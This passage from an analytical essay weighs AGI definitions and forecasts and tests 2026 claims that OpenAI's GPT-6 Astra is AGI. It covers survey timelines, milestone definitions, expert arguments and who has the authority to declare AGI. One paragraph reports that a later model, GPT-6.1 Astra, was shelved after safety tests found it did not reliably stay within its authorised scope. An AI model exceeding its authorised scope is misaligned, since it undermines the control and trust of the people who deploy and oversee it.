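| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Machines can do the same for every occupation | AI researchers | 2116 |

All these forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers in the 2023 survey hadn't even seen a reasoning model.

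### How much of the spread comes from the definition

The two Metaculus questions give the cleanest comparison of definitions, because their forecasters probably overlap a lot. The question with harder tests has a forecast about four years later. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups answered the same question, so the three-year difference between their medians shows the effect of choosing different respondents.

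Both effects are small compared with the 18-year gap between Metaculus's later date and the institute's expert median. The definition and the respondents both differ between these two forecasts, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes to the gap. The definition could plausibly account for a lot of it, because AI has to beat professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and falling short in just one would delay AGI.

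Suppose there are ten occupations, and AI overtakes the professionals in one of them in 2028 and in another every two years after that. It will be ahead in most of them by 2038 and in all of them by 2046. Two forecasters who agree about every occupation would give dates eight years apart if one's definition requires "most" and the other's requires "every".

The condition "if before 2100" also makes the institute's dates look earlier than they are. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

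$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

or 40%, so the year in which AGI becomes more likely than not must be later. (This is approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.) The question also asks what a panel will agree on. A forecaster who expects the panel to be slow to recognise AGI should give a later date than for AGI itself.

The year of a survey can affect forecasts more than the definition does. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same threshold in different ways can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. They also say that forecasts based on Metaculus's thresholds, including the one with robotics, have moved from about 50 years away to about five.

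Two forecasts may agree by coincidence. The superforecasters and the AI researchers both gave 2047, but they answered nearly three years apart, about different thresholds, and only the superforecasters' date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

### Why tasks and occupations gave such different dates

The 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey is harder to explain, because both medians come from AI researchers in the same survey and an occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too.

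The survey told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption in both questions, so Sarma and colleagues' claim that deployment explains part of the gap isn't convincing. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, but any gap this caused would come from misreading the questions rather than from a difference between the thresholds.

Another possibility is that the researchers read "every task" as "nearly every task". Suppose machines can do 98% of tasks, and a typical job involves 50 different tasks drawn at random. The chance that machines can do all 50 is

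$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

so nearly two thirds of jobs would still need a person for something. Anyone who imagined high-level machine intelligence in this looser way could reasonably expect full automation to take much longer.

The word "task" may also suggest something short and well-defined, such as translating a letter. But a translator also decides which jobs to accept, remembers what each client dislikes and apologises when a deadline slips. These are tasks too, but people may not think of them when they hear the word. As in METR's contrast between tidy tasks and messy real work, AI could do every part of a job that someone can list and still struggle with the job.

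None of this shows that either 2047 or 2116 is correct. Taken literally, the thresholds are too similar to justify a 69-year gap, so at least one median is better evidence about how people understood the question than about AI. Even the answers to the first question varied widely. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, 20 years before the median date.

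### Milestones on the way to AGI

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones instead of a single date for AGI. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, gives their definitions:

- An automated coder can replace the entire software engineering staff of a project to build AGI.
- A superhuman AI researcher can fully automate AI research and development.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further ahead of the project's best human researcher than that person is ahead of the median one. The lead has to be twice as large.
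- A top-human-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence has the same kind of double lead as the superintelligent researcher, but over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The automated coder is much narrower than any threshold in the table. A coding agent that was useless at law, medicine and teaching could qualify, and so could a tuned variant. A forecast for an automated coder therefore can't be compared directly with the institute's date for AGI. Someone could expect an automated coder in a few years and AGI in 25 without contradiction.

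The fourth milestone is closest to the working definition of AGI. It is stricter about depth, because it compares the AI with the top experts in each field, but it does not separately require the AI to learn efficiently.

The "twice as large" conditions depend on a scale that the definitions don't specify. Suppose the best researcher gets 10 times as much done as the median one. If the gap is measured as a difference, it is 9 times the median researcher's output, so a superintelligent researcher must exceed the best one by 18 times that output, for a total of 28. If the gap is measured as a ratio, doubling it on a logarithmic scale turns a factor of 10 into a factor of 100, so the AI must get 100 times as much done as the best researcher and 1,000 times as much as the median.

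Todd's forecasts also show why separate milestones help. He gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029, and thinks fully general AI could follow soon afterwards. He also says that extrapolating AI companies' revenues suggests AI that can do a wide range of jobs by 2030. Only the first forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development. If he had given only a date for AGI, readers couldn't tell whether it assumed this speed-up.

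### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In *AI is now superior to humans*, Goldstuck reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, when asked about AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said readers could decide for themselves, though he thought "we're there".

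In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman made a vaguer claim. He said OpenAI once expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI existed, but this hadn't happened. He thought Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. OpenAI didn't call Astra AGI on its launch page.

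Three days after the launch, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts this as his third such declaration. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a \$1 billion company, but he didn't mention that test in September. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* adds that he had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless, and that his post called for getting 400,000 Nvidia chips online.

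Both men profit if people believe them, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make them wrong. Neither gave a definition, which is a bigger problem because it leaves nothing specific to check.

### Does Astra meet the definition of agentic AI?

Under the working definition, agentic AI pursues a goal fairly reliably through many actions in environments not fully specified in advance. Astra clearly pursues goals through many actions. It finished long games on ARC-AGI-3 without instructions, and Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and testing software among Astra's uses.

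The evidence about open-ended environments is weaker, because the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules, even if players have to discover them. Cybersecurity may be a better example, because nobody can list unknown flaws in advance. According to Goldstuck, OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new security flaws and find ways to break into well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. This is the company's own assessment, but OpenAI took it seriously enough to restrict some of the model's cyber functions.

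Astra's results are least impressive on reliability. OpenAI reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests complex professional tasks in real software, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. On AutomationBench, Astra scored only 41.4%, though that is more than twice the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But these averages don't show whether Astra completes some tasks dependably or most tasks occasionally.

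The scores also don't show whether Astra stays within the limits of its instructions. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the later model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. This shows why a reliability rating should cover more than completed tasks, though it isn't direct evidence about the original Astra.

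Astra should count as agentic AI, as earlier coding agents did. People who want to use it still need to know which tasks it can do reliably enough.

### Does Astra meet the definition of AGI?

The working definition of AGI requires efficient learning and expert-level performance across most cognitive domains. The evidence that Astra performs at expert level is excellent in mathematics but thin elsewhere. In OpenAI's announcement, the head of applied research at Harvey, a legal AI company, says that Astra approaches legal work like a discerning lawyer. But Harvey is OpenAI's business partner, and this praise doesn't show how Astra's work compares with that of lawyers.

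OpenAI's GDPval is a more relevant test because it covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Tech Trenches found no GDPval result for Astra in the launch announcement or the system card, the technical document published with the model. A good score would have been better evidence of breadth than another mathematics result, but it wouldn't have settled the question, because GDPval tests single tasks rather than jobs that last for months.

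A broad index also gives little reason to single out Astra. Goldstuck reports that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 66. A few days later, *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) gave Astra and Fable 5.1 the same score, 53, on a revised version of the index. If Astra's breadth makes it an AGI, Fable 5.1 probably is one too. In Hong's tests at Epoch AI, even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard for employees.

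The evidence for efficient learning is much stronger. Live Science reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures must come from the runs with OpenAI's adapter, because a system that beat the baseline on so many levels would have scored higher than 62.7%.

Brockman gives another hint that Astra can generalise. During 2026, OpenAI's staff painstakingly wrote instructions to show its models the right way to do things at the company. He told Stratechery that a number of these instructions now make Astra's results worse, because it finds better approaches by itself. This is an anecdote from the seller, but if it's right, some tuning that helped earlier models now hinders Astra.

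Brockman's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a scratchpad, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. He said notes had worked far better than people expected two years earlier.

The working definition allows notes, so Brockman's answer is acceptable in principle. But neither ARC-AGI-3 nor the office-work benchmarks show that Astra can learn an unfamiliar procedure from a few examples and still follow it a week later. There is also no good evidence that it can run projects lasting months, since even the report that it can finish a week's work is second-hand.

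Nobody has shown whether Astra meets the working definition of AGI, because several of the tests that would settle the question are missing.

### The AGI Society's assessment

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal for AGI researchers, published a similar assessment, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), a week after the launch. The assessment compares Astra with a long list of proposed tests, from Alan Turing's imitation game to Morris and colleagues' levels. The Society notes that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. It finds evidence for several of the proposed abilities, but no direct evaluation of Astra on others.

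Where results for Astra are missing, the society sometimes relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. It does this for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. This seems reasonable for conversation, since a new model is unlikely to be much worse at it. But new models can lose abilities, so Astra's level should be based on tests of Astra wherever possible.

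The AGI Society is stricter about a result from a more capable model. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. An internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The society points out that Astra can't necessarily do alone what several systems did together. This is right if the level is assigned to a single model. If OpenAI sold the two models as one product, customers could reasonably count the proof as the product's work.

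### The case that AGI has arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, believes that AGI arrived with large language models. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* explains that Agüera y Arcas distinguishes generality from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could be asked to do almost anything. They gained this generality because predicting the next word in any text requires a lot of knowledge about the world. They can also use other software to make up for their weaknesses.

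This fits the term's history fairly well. Goertzel's early definition included learning to solve unfamiliar problems, and he still calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Requiring expert-level performance in most fields adds a standard that no person meets, and we don't usually conclude from this that people lack general intelligence.

Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a test that sceptics took seriously. In spring 2026, when leading models scored below 1% on it, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Within months, Astra scored 62.7% even in the standard harness. People who insisted that AI must learn unfamiliar things can't treat that result as irrelevant.

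Agüera y Arcas's argument doesn't support Huang's claim that AGI arrived with Astra. If the early language models were already AGI, then AGI arrived years before September 2026. Agüera y Arcas's definition also makes the term much less useful for planning, because governments don't need to prepare for something that has already happened.

### The case that it hasn't

Todd argues for setting the AGI threshold at the human level because AI that reached it would have far greater effects on the economy. AI that can do only some of what people do is a tool that makes them more productive, whereas AI that can do almost everything could work independently, add to the workforce and carry out AI research. Calling today's systems AGI makes human-level AI sound less important than it would be.

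He reads the AGI standard in OpenAI's charter to mean that an employer would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. He wrote before Astra, and some of the weaknesses he lists, such as trouble with simple web navigation, now look dated. But the hiring standard doesn't depend on those weaknesses, and none of Astra's published results come close to showing that Astra meets it. To people who say that AI needs only the right harness to become AGI, he answers that if nobody has built that harness, we don't have AGI yet.

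Some AGI pioneers also think something is missing. Goertzel says that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Doing the same work faster seems to be a strength, at least for the tasks he tried. Joscha Bach, another pioneer, says a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do while reading far less than they have. That is a fair complaint about efficiency, but it sets a stricter standard than comparing how quickly people and AI learn a new task.

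Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, objects that Huang gave neither evidence nor a definition. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had already proposed ten tasks for AI and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus told Business Today that Astra meets only one or two. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Hardly any well-educated adult could write such a screenplay, so failing that task is weak evidence that AI is below the human level.

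Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, would look for AGI in real (after-inflation) interest rates, which should rise if investors expect AI to make the economy grow much faster. His rule of thumb is one extra percentage point for each extra point of growth. Roytburg reports that real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021 but that Astra hardly affected them. Halperin attributes the rise partly to spending on data centres. Roytburg also cites research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases.

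This tests whether investors expect AI to transform the economy, which is different from whether a model is an AGI. Rates might not move if investors failed to recognise an AGI, or if they expected laws to keep it out of most jobs. But Halperin's argument counts against anyone who says AGI has arrived and that AGI will obviously lead to explosive growth.

The verdict on Astra therefore depends heavily on the definition:

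| Definition or test | Does Astra qualify as AGI? |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: an open-ended range of tasks | Yes, but so did the first large language models |
| Huang in March 2026: can create a \$1 billion company | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Marcus and Brundage: at least eight of ten tasks | No, by Marcus's count |
| Halperin: a large effect on real interest rates | No |
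| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a person | Not shown by ARC-AGI-3 alone |
| The working definition: expert-level breadth and efficient learning | Learns efficiently in games; the rest not shown |

### Who has the authority to decide?

According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), the contract between the two companies until April 2026 would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created AGI as its charter defines it.

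Under the current terms, which date from 27 April 2026, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that there is no longer an independent panel to declare that AGI exists, and that OpenAI doesn't have to announce it.

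A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Microsoft thus gave up a valuable right partly because disagreement about what counts as AGI left it worried that OpenAI might trigger the clause.

Tech Trenches points out that Brockman's welcome to the AGI era came 129 days after the new deal. The timing is suggestive, but the deal changed OpenAI's incentives in both directions. Under the old terms, OpenAI had a motive to declare AGI because doing so could free it from obligations to Microsoft. A declaration no longer affects the contract, so that motive is gone. But Microsoft also no longer has a reason to challenge a declaration, and no panel has to check it.

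*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes judging such claims by scoring each definition on five criteria, then asking who wrote it, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it and who may revise the definition. It argues that more evidence about AI won't be enough to end the dispute, because the definitions reflect different views of what is worth measuring.

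The paper applies the procedure to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supports the claim, while those based on levels of capability, intelligence testing and skill acquisition do not. The economic definition gives no verdict without evidence that AI can replace workers. A final position rejects treating AGI as a yes-or-no question.

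These results rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and one part is out of date. Leading models have since far exceeded the top competition score of 24% on ARC puzzles that the paper cites to illustrate the skill-acquisition approach. The paper's author also chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone. According to the paper, other people still need to apply the procedure independently to see whether they get similar results.

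The questions about authority are useful even without the scores. Brockman and Huang fail nearly all of them because they gave no definition, stand to benefit, and certified the result themselves. Marcus does better because he and Brundage set the tasks and the pass mark in advance, but he is scoring Astra against his own list after years of criticising the industry. The Forecasting Research Institute requires most of a panel to agree, so one company can't decide alone, although the panellists could share blind spots.

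The paper concludes that public institutions need the ability to challenge, certify and revise definitions they take from elsewhere. This seems right when a definition has legal consequences. Two companies can define AGI however they like in their own contract, but a government that used the same definition in a law would let those companies influence when the law applied. A government should set its own threshold, choose testers with no financial stake in the result, and decide beforehand how to revise the threshold.
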